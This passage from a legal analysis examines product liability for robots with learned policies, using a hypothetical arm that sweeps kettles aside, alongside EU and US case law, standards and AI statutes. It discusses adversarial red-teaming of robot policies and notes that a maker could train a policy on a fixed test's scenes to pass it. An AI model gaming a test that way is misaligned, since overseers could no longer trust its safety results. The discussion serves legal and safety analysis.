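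A maker that cared only about this defence would sell an arm it can't update, so that its control ended at the sale. This incentive is perverse because an update is the easiest way to remove the sweep.

A separate defence covers defects that probably arose after the sale. It is little use to the maker of a learned robot, because Article 11(2) withdraws it where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these are within the maker's control. So a maker whose update introduces a new sweep of the arm can't escape liability by pointing out that the arm was safe when it was sold, and would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the new sweep.

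### *Commission v United Kingdom*

The leading case on the defence concerned the drafting of a statute and involved no injury. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 reworded the defence set out in the 1985 Directive. Under section 4(1)(e), the maker has to show that a producer of similar goods could not have been expected to discover the defect, given the knowledge of the time. The European Commission made six complaints about the Act in 1989. By 1995 it had dropped all but the one about this section, which it took to court.

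In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the Commission argued that the British wording would excuse makers who took their industry's standard precautions, and so turn strict liability into negligence. The government replied that the Act set the same objective test as the Directive, and that British courts had to interpret it that way in any case.

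The judges said the Directive requires a court to consider scientific and technical knowledge in general, including the most advanced, rather than the practices and safety standards of the maker's own industry. The court presumes that the maker had this knowledge, regardless of what its engineers had read. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The judges acknowledged that accessibility would be difficult to interpret and left that task to national courts.

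Britain won the case. The Act put the burden of proof on the maker and didn't restrict the knowledge that counted, and section 1(1) required courts to interpret it in line with the Directive. The Commission couldn't cite any British judgment that conflicted with the Directive. Makers gained little from the ruling, because it assumed that British courts would apply the strict version of the defence.

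Under the ruling, a maker cannot defend itself by arguing that no competitor runs adversarial tests. Industry custom carries some weight in a negligence claim, but it is irrelevant to the European defence, as is the field in which the knowledge arose. If researchers working on self-driving cars had published a method that also worked on kitchen robots, a court would presume that the arm's maker knew about it.

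Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the judges, went further. legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, which reproduces a later English judgment, quotes his view that a maker no longer faces an unforeseeable risk once one scientist has warned that the product may be dangerous, even if every other scientist disagrees. The European judges didn't expressly approve this passage, but both sides in the English case accepted it as the law.

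Tesauro also recognised that access to information depends on where it originates, its language and the journal's circulation. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* recounts an example well known to lawyers. An American university publishes a study in an international English-language journal, and an academic in Manchuria publishes similar research in Chinese in a local journal that nobody outside the region receives. A European maker has to know about the American study but can't fairly be expected to know about the Manchurian one.

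### Infected blood

The later English case concerned 114 people who caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products from March 1988 onwards. Doctors and blood services had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, and they put the share in the United Kingdom at 1% to 3%, but they couldn't tell which bags were infected. The blood services argued that the public was entitled to expect only reasonably available precautions. They also argued that, even if the blood was defective, the defence must protect a producer who could not identify the infected bags.

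Mr Justice Burton rejected both arguments in the High Court's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). He held that the blood was defective and that it didn't matter whether anyone could have avoided the risk. He also held that the defence does not apply once people know of the general defect, or should know of it from accessible information. A producer that keeps supplying a product with a known risk takes the chance that the risk will materialise, even if it can't find the defect in a particular bag of blood. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* calls this the first major British decision on strict liability.

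The judgment was never tested on appeal. Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001), a written parliamentary answer, records that the government accepted an appeal might have clarified some points but did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty. In *Gee*, the case about artificial hips, Mrs Justice Andrews later took a different view on avoidable risks, but her view concerned the meaning of a defect and left the reasoning about known risks in place.

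Courts elsewhere in Europe had already disagreed about similar facts. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for someone injured by an exploding mineral water bottle, which had a hairline crack that seven factory inspections had missed. The court considered the bottle defective even though nobody could technically have detected the crack, and it rejected the state-of-the-art defence. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence and ruled against a patient who had received HIV-infected blood. It found the blood defective, but the donor had caught the virus too recently for any test to show it.

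Burton's approach is more convincing. The Dutch blood service knew that a very recent infection could go undetected, and estimated the risk to patients at one in a million. Supplying the blood anyway may well have been right, but the danger was known and somebody had to bear the loss. The German bottle case is also a warning to makers who rely on the number of tests they have run, since seven inspections didn't give the bottler a defence.

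The comparison with robots needs some care, because an infected bag differs from the other 99 in the batch. Burton called such a bag a "non-standard" product. The kettle arm is a standard product, since every unit has the same weights and behaves as the maker built it to, but the scene in front of it varies. Like the blood services, which knew of the danger but not which bags were infected, the arm's maker may know of a danger without knowing which arrangement of objects will set it off.

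### What exactly has to be discoverable

The outcome of a robot case depends on how broadly the court describes the defect that nobody could have discovered. The court could describe it as the general fragility of learned policies, the type of failure, or the exact trigger.

Engineers have known for years that a trained network can behave badly in situations unlike its training data. If the court picks general fragility, the defence would therefore have been unavailable for every VLA ever sold, whether or not anybody had invented adversarial testing. Claimants will like this reading, and Burton's point about makers who sell products with known risks gives it some support.

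But the description is too broad. Everyone also knows that new medicines can have unexpected side effects, so the same reasoning would abolish the defence for medicines, the products the legislators had most in mind. Burton's reasoning was narrower. The blood services knew that a particular infection occurred in their product and roughly how often, which is more specific than knowing that blood can carry diseases.

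The exact trigger is too narrow a description. The maker would only have to show that nobody could have predicted the exact arrangement of kettle, cup and lighting, which it could nearly always do. The defence would then excuse almost every learned failure, including failures the maker had seen in slightly different scenes during its own tests. The blood case is strong authority against this, because a maker that knows its arm reaches through obstacles but can't say which obstacle will be next is in the same position as the blood services.

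The remaining option, the type of failure, is the best answer. For the kettle arm, that means asking whether anyone could have discovered that this arm tends to reach through objects between it and its target. This type resembles the category that made the sweep foreseeable in a negligence claim, but a negligence court asks what a reasonable maker should have foreseen. Here the maker has to prove that even the best-informed expert could not have found the tendency.

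Lawyers will still argue about how to define the type of failure, as they would in a negligence claim. A court could settle this by asking what an engineer would have learned from finding the failure in a similar scene. Hitting a mug and hitting a kettle are the same type of failure if seeing one would have warned the maker about the other.

### Open papers, public code and unproven methods

RedVLA is about as accessible as knowledge can be, because anyone can download the paper in English, along with its code. Its non-commercial licence restricts use of the code, not knowledge of the method. If Tesauro was right that one isolated opinion is enough, the maker also can't object that no journal had reviewed the paper.

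The Manchurian journal would be much easier to find today. Hogan Lovells points out that the 1997 judgment dates from the early days of digital search, when people often had to visit a library for a copy of an article. A commentary on Mondaq describes AI tools that search the scientific literature and organise the results. Machine translation has also removed most of the language barrier, so a Chinese paper on a public server now takes a few minutes to find and read. Many robotics researchers work in China, and a European maker that ignored their papers would miss a good part of the field.

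If another company found the sweep in its own arms and kept the result secret, the kettle arm's maker had no access to that knowledge. But a maker that found the sweep in its own unpublished tests before the sale can hardly prove that nobody could have discovered it, even if no one else knew.

Makers have a better argument when a method exists but nobody has tried it on their kind of robot. A company that sells a walking humanoid could correctly say that RedVLA would not show when its robot falls over, because the program searches for hazards along the path of a gripper. The kettle arm is much closer to the robots in the RedVLA study, since it has a gripper and a VLA and works at a counter. Its maker would need to explain why the method could not have worked on it.

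Under the Directive, the defence fails if the knowledge of the time made discovery possible, even by an unproven method. Tesauro's isolated opinion would have been unproven too, but a scientist's warning that a danger exists is different from a means of finding it in a particular machine. The fairest way to decide is for the maker to run the method as published on the weights it shipped, with the computing power and hazard lists of the time. If the search finds the sweep, the defence fails, but if it works only after an expert has spent a year adapting it with ideas from later papers, the maker has a credible defence.

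### Three dates for the kettle arm

RedVLA appeared in April 2026, and the new Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Robot arms with identical model weights can therefore be treated differently in law, depending on whether they reached the market before or after each date.

| Arm | Directive | Knowledge that counts | Defence for the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold January 2026, never updated | 1985 | Up to January 2026 | Arguable but weak |
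| Sold January 2027 | 2024 | Until control ends | Closed |
| Sold January 2026, minor fix in 2027 | 1985 | Up to January 2026 | Arguable but weak |
| Sold January 2026, substantially modified by an update in 2027 | 2024 | Until control ends | Closed |

RedVLA didn't exist when the maker sold the arm in January 2026, but the maker must also prove that no other accessible knowledge would have revealed the defect. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's robotics team had described the robot whose gripper touched a person's hand, which is much the same failure but more alarming because it involved a person. Majumdar and colleagues' RoboART was also public, although it predicts failed grasps, not collisions.

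By January 2027 the method has been public for nine months, and it works on similar policies and arms. The European defence allows no grace period because it depends on whether the knowledge existed, so in principle even a method that appeared the week before the sale counts. An American jury might accept that a company needs a few months to turn a research program into a routine test, and *Boatland*, the Texas boat case, supports allowing that time.

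Under the 1985 Directive, the defence for an older arm depends on what was discoverable when the arm entered circulation. A minor fix in 2027 doesn't change that, even though the maker could have run the new search before sending the fix. The owner would have to bring a fault claim under national law instead. But if the update is substantial enough to make the arm a new product, the maker answers for everything discoverable in 2027 and afterwards.

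The period of control matters when testing methods improve after a sale. Suppose an arm sold in January 2027 has a second dangerous behaviour that no method available that year could find, and a suitable method appears in June 2029. If the arm hurts someone in 2028, the maker can use the defence. If it hurts someone in 2030 and the maker could still have updated it, the maker can no longer use the defence. This seems fair because the maker had the knowledge and the means to act, though it obliges companies to follow research about robots they stopped selling years ago.

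### Countries that exclude the defence

The defence has always been a compromise. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces it to the scandal over thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and some 4,000 babies were born with malformations. In 1976 the Commission proposed to hold makers liable even for defects that nobody could have detected, and in 1979 the European Parliament proposed to exempt them from liability for such defects. The member states couldn't agree, so the 1985 Directive included the defence and let each state drop it.

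Finland and Luxembourg dropped the defence altogether, while other countries dropped it only for certain products. Izquierdo Grau lists medicines and food in Spain, and blood and pharmaceutical products in France and Germany. None of the partial exclusions covers a kitchen robot.

Article 18 of the new Directive lets states keep their existing exclusions of the defence, provided they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. If Finland does this for all products, a robot's maker will not be able to use the defence against a person scalded in Helsinki, but will be able to use it against a person scalded by the same arm in Munich. States can also create new exclusions, but these must be limited to specific categories of products, justified by the public interest and proportionate. The state has to notify the Commission and then wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A rule about home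 robots with learned policies might qualify, but one that covered every product containing AI would probably be too general to count as a specific category.

### Whether the defence should cover AI at all

Izquierdo Grau, a private-law scholar at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, would confine the defence to medicines and food. The article appeared in 2024 and discusses the Commission's proposal, not the final Directive, but most of its arguments still apply. One is that AI products are inherently unpredictable and their makers know this, so they can't call the resulting harm an unknown risk. Another is that makers can keep updating these products, so they shouldn't be able to rely on the defence. Izquierdo Grau cites several authors, and a 2019 report by an expert group advising the Commission, in support of denying the defence when an algorithm makes an unpredictable decision.

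Others expect the defence to survive. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, quoted by Izquierdo Grau, think it will play a key role for automated vehicles, especially those with learning algorithms, although its requirements are very high. Most respondents to the Commission's consultation also opposed deleting it. According to Izquierdo Grau, the European Law Institute and others take a middle position. They would keep the defence but interpret it in light of how easy it has become to find scientific knowledge.

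Izquierdo Grau's argument from unpredictability is the weaker of the two. It relies on describing the danger broadly, as general fragility, and would also abolish the defence for medicines. The article also argues that a self-driving car's decisions are fairly predictable because they draw on data from the whole fleet. That offers little reassurance about learned policies, since the kettle arm also had plenty of data, but all of it came from tidy counters.

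The argument from control is better because it rests on a real difference between robots and pills. A drug company can't change a tablet after somebody has swallowed it, whereas a robot maker can send new weights overnight. But the legislators have already acted on this difference by extending the relevant time to the whole period of the maker's control. The defence therefore protects a robot maker only until soon after the danger becomes discoverable.

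The remaining disagreement is about who should pay for harm from dangers nobody could have discovered. Makers say that liability can't prompt precautions against such dangers and that it discourages new products. The best reply, from the New Jersey court in *Beshada*, is that an industry's spending on safety research partly determines which dangers people can find. This is especially true of robots, because robot companies employ many of the people who could invent new ways to find dangers. The practical stakes may be modest. Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation that studied the economic effects of the defence for the Commission, found that its use in Europe was "still rather limited".

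Under Britain's 1987 Act, the relevant knowledge is what existed when the maker supplied the product. An English court could therefore excuse a maker that ignored a search method published a year after the sale, even if it was still updating the arm every month. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, included product liability in the programme of work it announced in September 2025. For robots, the most useful change to the defence would be to adopt the European rule on continuing control.

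### How much adversarial methods have changed

For the kettle arm, the defence was probably unavailable even before anyone published an adversarial search. As soon as the first such arm existed, an engineer could have found the sweep without advanced science by putting a kettle of cold water between the arm and the cup and asking for the cup. Suppose the arm hits the kettle in 40% of such scenes, which is roughly how often RedVLA's hand-arranged scenes triggered harm in the least susceptible model. Ten tries would then have a 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, chance of showing at least one sweep. Even if the arm hit the kettle only 5% of the time, 60 tries would give about a 95% chance.

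Adversarial methods make more difference when nobody would think to stage the dangerous scene by hand. For example, a robot arm that takes spoken instructions might jerk violently when a smoke alarm of a certain pitch goes off. The published programs vary objects, wording, lighting and camera images, but not background noise. If no one had reported a failure like this, the maker would have a respectable defence, although a judge might object that existing science was enough to test a voice-controlled robot by setting off an alarm beside it. Once a program that varies sounds is public, no maker of voice-controlled arms can use the defence for this kind of failure, even if it never read about the program.

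Better search methods also give makers a way to prove the defence, which used to be close to impossible. Until recently, a company could only call experts to testify that nobody had heard of the problem. Now it can run the most advanced methods accessible up to the accident on the shipped weights and report the results. If 200 independent searches with a fair list of hazards all miss the danger, the chance that any one such search would find it is below about 1.5% by the rule of three. A judge could reasonably call such a danger undiscoverable, provided the maker had not left out the obvious experiment with the kettle.

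## Standards and statutes that mention adversarial testing

A legislature or standards body could resolve much of the argument about reasonable care by specifying which tests a robot maker must run and what it gains by running them. Several written rules mention adversarial testing, but most concern other kinds of AI or harms very different from a scald. Even a rule written for the kettle arm might not decide a lawsuit, because American courts seldom treat a standard as decisive.

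### What courts do with technical standards

In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near the word "liability". They read the results and kept the 107 decisions that discussed standards in some depth. They conclude that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to make a company liable.

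"Almost never" is a judgement from reading the cases, not a measured rate. Hurwitz and Lu warn that the sample is not comprehensive. It also contains only reported decisions, so it misses cases that were dropped because the company's compliance persuaded the other side. They disclose in unusual detail that they used ChatGPT to look for patterns and draft the survey, and at least one footnote combines two unrelated cases under one name. A lawyer should check the individual citations, but the main finding is believable because it fits *The T.J. Hooper* and much else in American tort law.

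A standard's usefulness as evidence often depends on what a party is trying to prove. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a federal appeals court let an expert use a standard published after the machine was made to show that a safer design had been feasible. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, Mississippi's highest court refused to treat a standard from 1975 as proof of what the industry had known in 1974. If a standards body published a test for learned policies in 2028, someone hurt by a robot arm sold in 2026 could cite it to support a claim that a guard was feasible. They would need something older, such as the RedVLA paper, to show what the maker should have known.

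Standards also matter when a jury considers punitive damages. Hurwitz and Lu find that courts generally refuse to award them against a company that complied with the relevant standards. For a large maker, this protection could be worth more than any help compliance gives in defending against the underlying claim, since punitive damages made up $200 million of the roughly $243 million Tesla owed in *Benavides*.

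Pennsylvania goes furthest in excluding evidence of compliance with standards. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), its Supreme Court held that a maker can't use compliance with industry standards or government regulations to show that a design isn't defective. The court reasoned that such evidence says nothing about the product itself and draws attention to the maker's conduct. On that reasoning, a court would exclude a certificate that the kettle arm had passed an approved test. A result showing that the arm went round the kettle in 990 of 1,000 runs should be treated differently, because it describes how the arm behaves.

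Hurwitz and Lu call red-team reports "quasi-standard forms", along with the model cards and system cards that developers publish about their AI models. Courts are more comfortable with a standard that reflects tested, stable engineering practice, and red teaming hasn't reached that stage. One company might report 20 scenes that an engineer arranged by hand, while another might report 50,000 automated searches. An expert can tell the jury what the maker looked for and found, but can't say that the maker met an established standard for red teaming.

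More formal standards cover the company as a whole. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI risks, and a company can obtain a certificate that it meets them. Hurwitz and Lu point out that this is a management system, not a measurable safety property. The kettle arm's maker could hold the certificate and still sell an arm that sweeps kettles off counters.

When no standard fits a product, experts borrow from other standards. In *Jaycox v. Terex*, a court let an expert rely on "equivalent" standards and left the other side to dispute their weight. A claimant's expert could therefore try to apply a testing method from self-driving cars to a kitchen robot, if they can explain why the comparison is fair.

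### Four benchmarks at a brake-shoe factory

On 19 November 2008 Cristono Almonte, a machine operator in Medina, New York, reached across a moving conveyor to straighten a brake shoe that had fallen over. A chain caught his glove and dragged his hand to a computer-controlled ram, which crushed it. Averna Vision & Robotics had designed the machine to sort brake shoes by size. The machine had no learned policy, but the dispute about standards would be much the same if it had.

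In *Almonte v. Averna Vision & Robotics, Inc* (2015), Almonte's expert, a safety engineer, said the conveyor needed a guard and cited several standards and regulations. Judge Wolford had to decide which of them a jury could hear about.

| What the expert relied on | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical engineers' conveyor standard, rules on guards | Allowed | It existed when Averna made the machine, and the expert applied it to the facts |
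| The same standard, rules on emergency stops | Excluded | The expert didn't know exactly where Almonte had stood and measured no distances |
| Federal workplace regulation on machine guards | Excluded | It binds employers, and nothing showed that manufacturers used it as their own standard |
| Trade association's brochure on safety labels | Excluded | It came out in 2006, and Averna had installed the machine in 2004 |

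The design claim survived because one good benchmark was enough, but each of the exclusions has a likely equivalent in a robot case. A regulation on how warehouse owners should supervise robots is weak evidence of how a manufacturer should build them. A testing standard from 2028 won't show what the industry expected in 2026. An expert may say the maker "failed to red-team" without having run a search on the shipped weights in a setting like the kitchen where the accident happened. That expert is in the same position as the one who never measured the distance to the emergency stop.

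Courts disagree about whether experts can cite the workplace regulation against manufacturers, and Wolford acknowledged that other federal judges in New York had allowed it. An expert has a better chance of being allowed to cite a rule written for someone else if they can show that robot makers actually use it.

### Breaking a safety rule and keeping one

Under Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a product that breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the court takes that into account but can still find it defective. The section applies to claims about design and warnings, and it covers only statutes and government regulations, so breaking a private standard is merely evidence of a defect.

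Similarly, under negligence law, a company that breaks a safety statute may be negligent for that reason alone, but obeying the statute is only the minimum for reasonable care.

Suppose a state required adversarial testing before release, and the kettle arm's maker skipped it. Section 4 might not make every arm defective, because it concerns the *product's* failure to comply, and an untested arm can be identical to a tested one. New York's highest court faced a comparable problem in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical licence. The court held that a jury can infer negligence from the breach of a statute only if the two are logically connected, and the lack of a licence didn't show that he had treated her badly. By the same reasoning, the lack of a test report doesn't show that an arm is dangerous.

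A rule that limits what the robot may do avoids this difficulty. If a regulation said that a kitchen robot must not displace a full container while reaching for something else, the sweep itself would violate it. A legislature that requires testing instead should also state how a maker's failure to test affects a lawsuit. In the European Union, the 2024 Directive's presumption for breach of mandatory safety requirements might settle that, but only if a court accepts that a duty to test is such a requirement.

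Some American legislatures have made compliance with a standard more than evidence of reasonable care. Hurwitz and Lu describe a Michigan statute that presumes a maker is not liable if its product met the relevant federal standards. Texas has a similar presumption, but in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) the state's Court of Appeals in Dallas let the injured person rebut it with evidence that a federal car-safety standard was inadequate. Federal law can also bar a state claim altogether, as it did in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where the regulator had deliberately given car makers a choice of designs. These defenses all depend on a government standard that addresses the risk, and the kettle arm's maker can't point to a federal standard for testing learned policies.

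### Robot safety rules

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It relies on safety functions that engineers can verify, such as protective stops and limits on speed and force, rather than on searching a learned policy for dangerous behaviour. It was written for industrial sites, so it does not cover a household arm. A claimant could still use it as evidence that reliable stops are feasible, though *Almonte* suggests that the maker would object to the use of a factory standard in a case about a kitchen robot.

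A welding arm is usually safest with its power off, but a humanoid that has to balance will fall over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect, so it needs a different safeguard. ISO 25785-1, a draft standard, covers industrial robots that actively keep their balance. Because a draft shows which problems engineers have recognised, it may help to prove that a fall was foreseeable, but it is poor evidence of what the industry had agreed to do about falls.

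The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, says that the control systems of machines with some autonomy must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space. That rule would cover an arm that swung into the next room's doorway, but the sweep happens within the arm's normal reach while it does the job it was sold to do. The maker must also assess and reduce the machine's risks. An adversarial search would be a good way to find such risks, but the Regulation doesn't require one.

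The Regulation requires an outside body to assess certain machine-learning systems that have "self-evolving" behaviour and perform safety functions. A learned guard on the kettle arm performs a safety function, so it might need outside assessment, but the policy that knocks over the kettle might not, because its function is to fetch cups. The maker could also argue that a network with frozen weights doesn't evolve. The Regulation excludes some household appliances that EU rules on electrical and radio equipment already cover, so the maker would first have to work out which rules apply.

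### Adversarial testing in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems, which can include AI used as a safety component of a regulated product. Providers must identify foreseeable risks and test the system before it reaches the market, against measures and thresholds set in advance. The system must also withstand errors, faults, and attacks such as inputs designed to make the model fail.

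An adversarial search would help with all of this, but a maker can test against a preset threshold using only ordinary trials. If the threshold is completing 95% of fetches without dropping the cup, the arm can pass even if it knocks kettles aside. The duty to withstand attacks doesn't cover this failure, because nobody attacked the arm.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The 2026 amendments changed the timetable and the Act's treatment of machinery, so a robot maker can't rely on the 2024 version of the Act.

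Elsewhere, the Act expressly requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The testing is meant to find large-scale dangers. Suppose the kettle arm's policy was developed from such a model. The model's provider might have spent months checking whether it helps people make weapons without learning anything about how the arm handles kettles, so the robot maker can't present that work as a test of its arm.

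Under Article 40, a provider that follows the EU's officially recognised standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as those standards cover them. Hurwitz and Lu stress that this presumption concerns regulation. In a claim for compensation, national law determines whether the provider was careless, and the presumption doesn't automatically settle that question.

### Defences in Texas and Colorado

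Two American states have passed laws that offer companies a defence for adversarial testing, but neither would help a robot maker much against a claim by someone who had been scalded.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives a defence to a defendant that discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial or red-team testing. But the Act mostly prohibits intentional conduct, such as developing AI with the aim of inciting people to harm themselves or of unlawfully discriminating against them. A maker whose robot arm hits a kettle by accident doesn't violate the Act, so it doesn't need the defence. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act.

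Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, a company could defend itself by showing that it had found and cured a violation through adversarial testing or red teaming. The bill also presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it complied with the law's requirements. That presumption applied only when the attorney general sued, and the state could rebut it, so the law did not quite equate testing with reasonable care.

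The 2024 law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about people's access to things like education, work, housing, credit, insurance and health care. Developers must document known limitations, and people who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for a human to review it. The kettle arm decides only how to reach a cup, so the bill does not appear to cover it.

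The two states' laws still have some value as evidence, because they show that legislators in 2024 and 2025 knew about adversarial testing and thought it worth rewarding. That makes it harder for a maker to say in 2027 that the idea was obscure, but it doesn't show that a suitable method existed for robots.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from July 2026, would directly connect testing to product liability. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, drafted it for any state legislature to adopt. The bill would classify frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would still apply the state's existing rules on defects, but would also have to consider whether the developer's testing before release was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence".

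For the kettle arm, scope would cover whether the testers' list of hazards included hot liquids, and rigour would cover how many searches they ran and how they varied them. The bill also calls for developers to evaluate control mechanisms under realistic conditions and not just in a laboratory or sandbox, so a maker would have to try its guard in something like a real kitchen. The testers need enough independence, expertise, time and access to find foreseeable failures. An internal team might have these if the sales department can't overrule it. The developer should test again after it fine-tunes the model or materially improves it, so one good search in 2026 wouldn't cover an update in 2027.

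The bill offers no safe harbour, so complying with regulations or voluntary standards doesn't by itself defeat a claim. Keeping up with the state of the art doesn't either if the developer fell short of the practices that the bill lists. A developer also can't argue that the model acted unexpectedly, which would be the most natural defence when a failure comes from learned behaviour.

#### Which robots would count

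The bill's definition of "frontier model" covers models of any size, not only the enormous data-centre systems the term suggests. A model qualifies if it can perform tasks in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language and planning, and could cause death, serious injury or certain other grave harms if it ran without meaningful human control. A developer counts as a "frontier developer" if it develops or controls a frontier model, or if it meets a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

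The kettle arm's policy probably qualifies. It interprets a spoken request and plans a sequence of movements, and boiling water can injure someone severely. The maker might reply that its network outputs only motor commands and can't reason. That reply is weaker if the policy was developed from a vision-language model, because the bill counts what a model can do through its initial design or later fine-tuning.

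The bill excludes a model designed and deployed exclusively for one well-defined task in a constrained environment. It would exclude a welding arm behind a fence, even one that used a learned policy. It would probably also exclude a humanoid that only moved boxes inside a barrier, until its owner removed the barrier and gave it other jobs. A pavement delivery robot is harder to classify. Its environment is unconstrained, but if it can only navigate, it may not work in two cognitive domains.

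A small robot company could therefore be regulated as a frontier developer. The bill also treats the developer of the underlying model as a manufacturer. That developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else altered the model in a way it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. A company that markets its model to robot makers would find that hard to prove.

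#### Conduct in a test for defects

The bill's testing factor fits awkwardly into defect law because whether the maker tested the arm doesn't change the arm itself, much as the court in *Valentine* reasoned. If a judge tells jurors to consider the quality of the testing when they decide whether the arm is defective, they may find a safe design defective because its testing was poorly documented, or excuse a dangerous one because the records look thorough.

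The factor makes more sense as a guide to how far the jury can trust the maker's evidence. If the maker says its guard prevents 60% of scalds, the scope, rigour and independence of the tests behind that figure matter. They also matter when the jury decides which risks were foreseeable. A legislature could get most of the benefit by limiting the factor to these two uses.

### Whether testing should earn a safe harbour

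A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it takes specified steps. In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, Rachum-Twaig argues that courts will struggle to set the right level of care for robots whose behaviour their designers can't fully foresee or explain, so the law should set parts of it in advance through a limited safe harbour. Makers would have to monitor their robots for abnormal behaviour, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and patching the robots after the sale. A maker that didn't take these steps would be presumed negligent. Taking them would protect it from product liability claims, but an injured person could still win by proving negligence.

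Adversarial testing isn't on the list, but the kettle arm example shows why it might belong there. Monitoring and patches help after something has gone wrong, so they protect the next person in the sweep's way better than the first. An emergency brake that someone has to press is little use when the kettle is already tipping. Adversarial testing before release is the only one of these precautions that could reveal the sweep before anyone boils water with the arm.

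Adding a test to the list would also give makers some certainty. A company can spend $500,000 on a search and still not know whether a jury will think it should have spent $1 million. A common test could also be cheaper, because makers could share scenes and software. The start-up with 5,000 arms could reasonably decline a $500,000 test, since fitting the guard would save it and its customers only $150,000 on balance. If a shared test cost $50,000, the start-up ought to run it if it had more than a one-in-three chance of finding the sweep. But each maker would still have to simulate its own robot, so sharing might not lower the price that much.

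#### Box-ticking

If a statute gave complete immunity to any maker that ran an approved search, it would reward makers for testing whether or not they fixed what they found. The kettle arm's maker would pay $500,000 for the search, find the sweep, and have no financial reason to spend another $300,000 on the guard. The fleet would cause $3.0 million of harm instead of $1.2 million, and the injured people would bear all of it.

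Rachum-Twaig's version is better because a person scalded by a danger that the maker knew about and ignored would have a strong negligence claim. Another sensible feature of Colorado's abandoned law was that it protected a company only if the company both found and cured a violation.

A maker can also pass a test without becoming much safer. If the rule specified RedVLA as published, the search could miss a kettle that started beyond its ten-centimetre range. If it specified a fixed set of scenes, the maker could train its policy on those scenes. The people who write the rule may also have an interest in keeping it easy. Hurwitz and Lu describe *Fayerweather v. Menard*, in which the evidence raised doubts about whether the committee behind a voluntary standard was broadly representative. They expect people injured by AI to attack standards as thin or captured by industry.

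#### Tests that go out of date

ISO 10218's previous edition dated from 2011, so the revision took 14 years. Search methods for learned policies advanced within seven months of RedVLA's publication. A statute that named the best search method of 2026 could still protect makers who used it in 2035, long after better searches had become easy to run on a laptop.

This is a serious objection to naming a method, but a weaker one to setting a level of performance. An outside examiner could plant ten known dangers in a robot's test scenes, or in a deliberately flawed copy of its policy, and require the maker's search to find nine of them. The examiner could change the dangers every year and keep them secret, which would also make it harder to train for the test. Somebody would have to pay the examiner, and a search that finds planted dangers may still miss natural ones.

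The protection should be open to challenge. Texas's rule for cars is a reasonable model. A maker that meets the standard starts with a presumption in its favour, which the injured person can defeat by showing that the standard was inadequate for the risk. Under a similar rule, the kettle arm's maker would get some credit for a competent search, but would lose it if the approved list of hazards had left out hot liquids, an obvious hazard.

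## Test records in court and the incentive not to test

Until a search finds the sweep, a claimant can argue only that the kettle arm's maker should have known about it (constructive knowledge). After the search, the maker does know, and the claimant can use its files to show what its engineers found, who read the report and what they did next. Some makers may therefore conclude that they are better off not searching.

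### What to do with a bad result

The maker can fix the arm, warn its owners, restrict where it works, or release it anyway and be ready to explain why. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's highest court described these duties as a continuum, ranging from cases where a warning is enough to cases where the product is too dangerous to sell.

The kettle arm's guard is too cheap to leave off without a good reason, but releasing a robot with a known flaw isn't always careless. The maker might have surveyed a thousand kitchens and found that kettles almost never get in the way, or run trials in which the guard froze the arm while it held a pan of hot oil. The maker should record those reasons when it decides, because a jury will probably distrust reasons that first appear after an accident.

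### The Pinto crash tests

On 28 May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at 28 to 37 mph. The Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that amount in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981).

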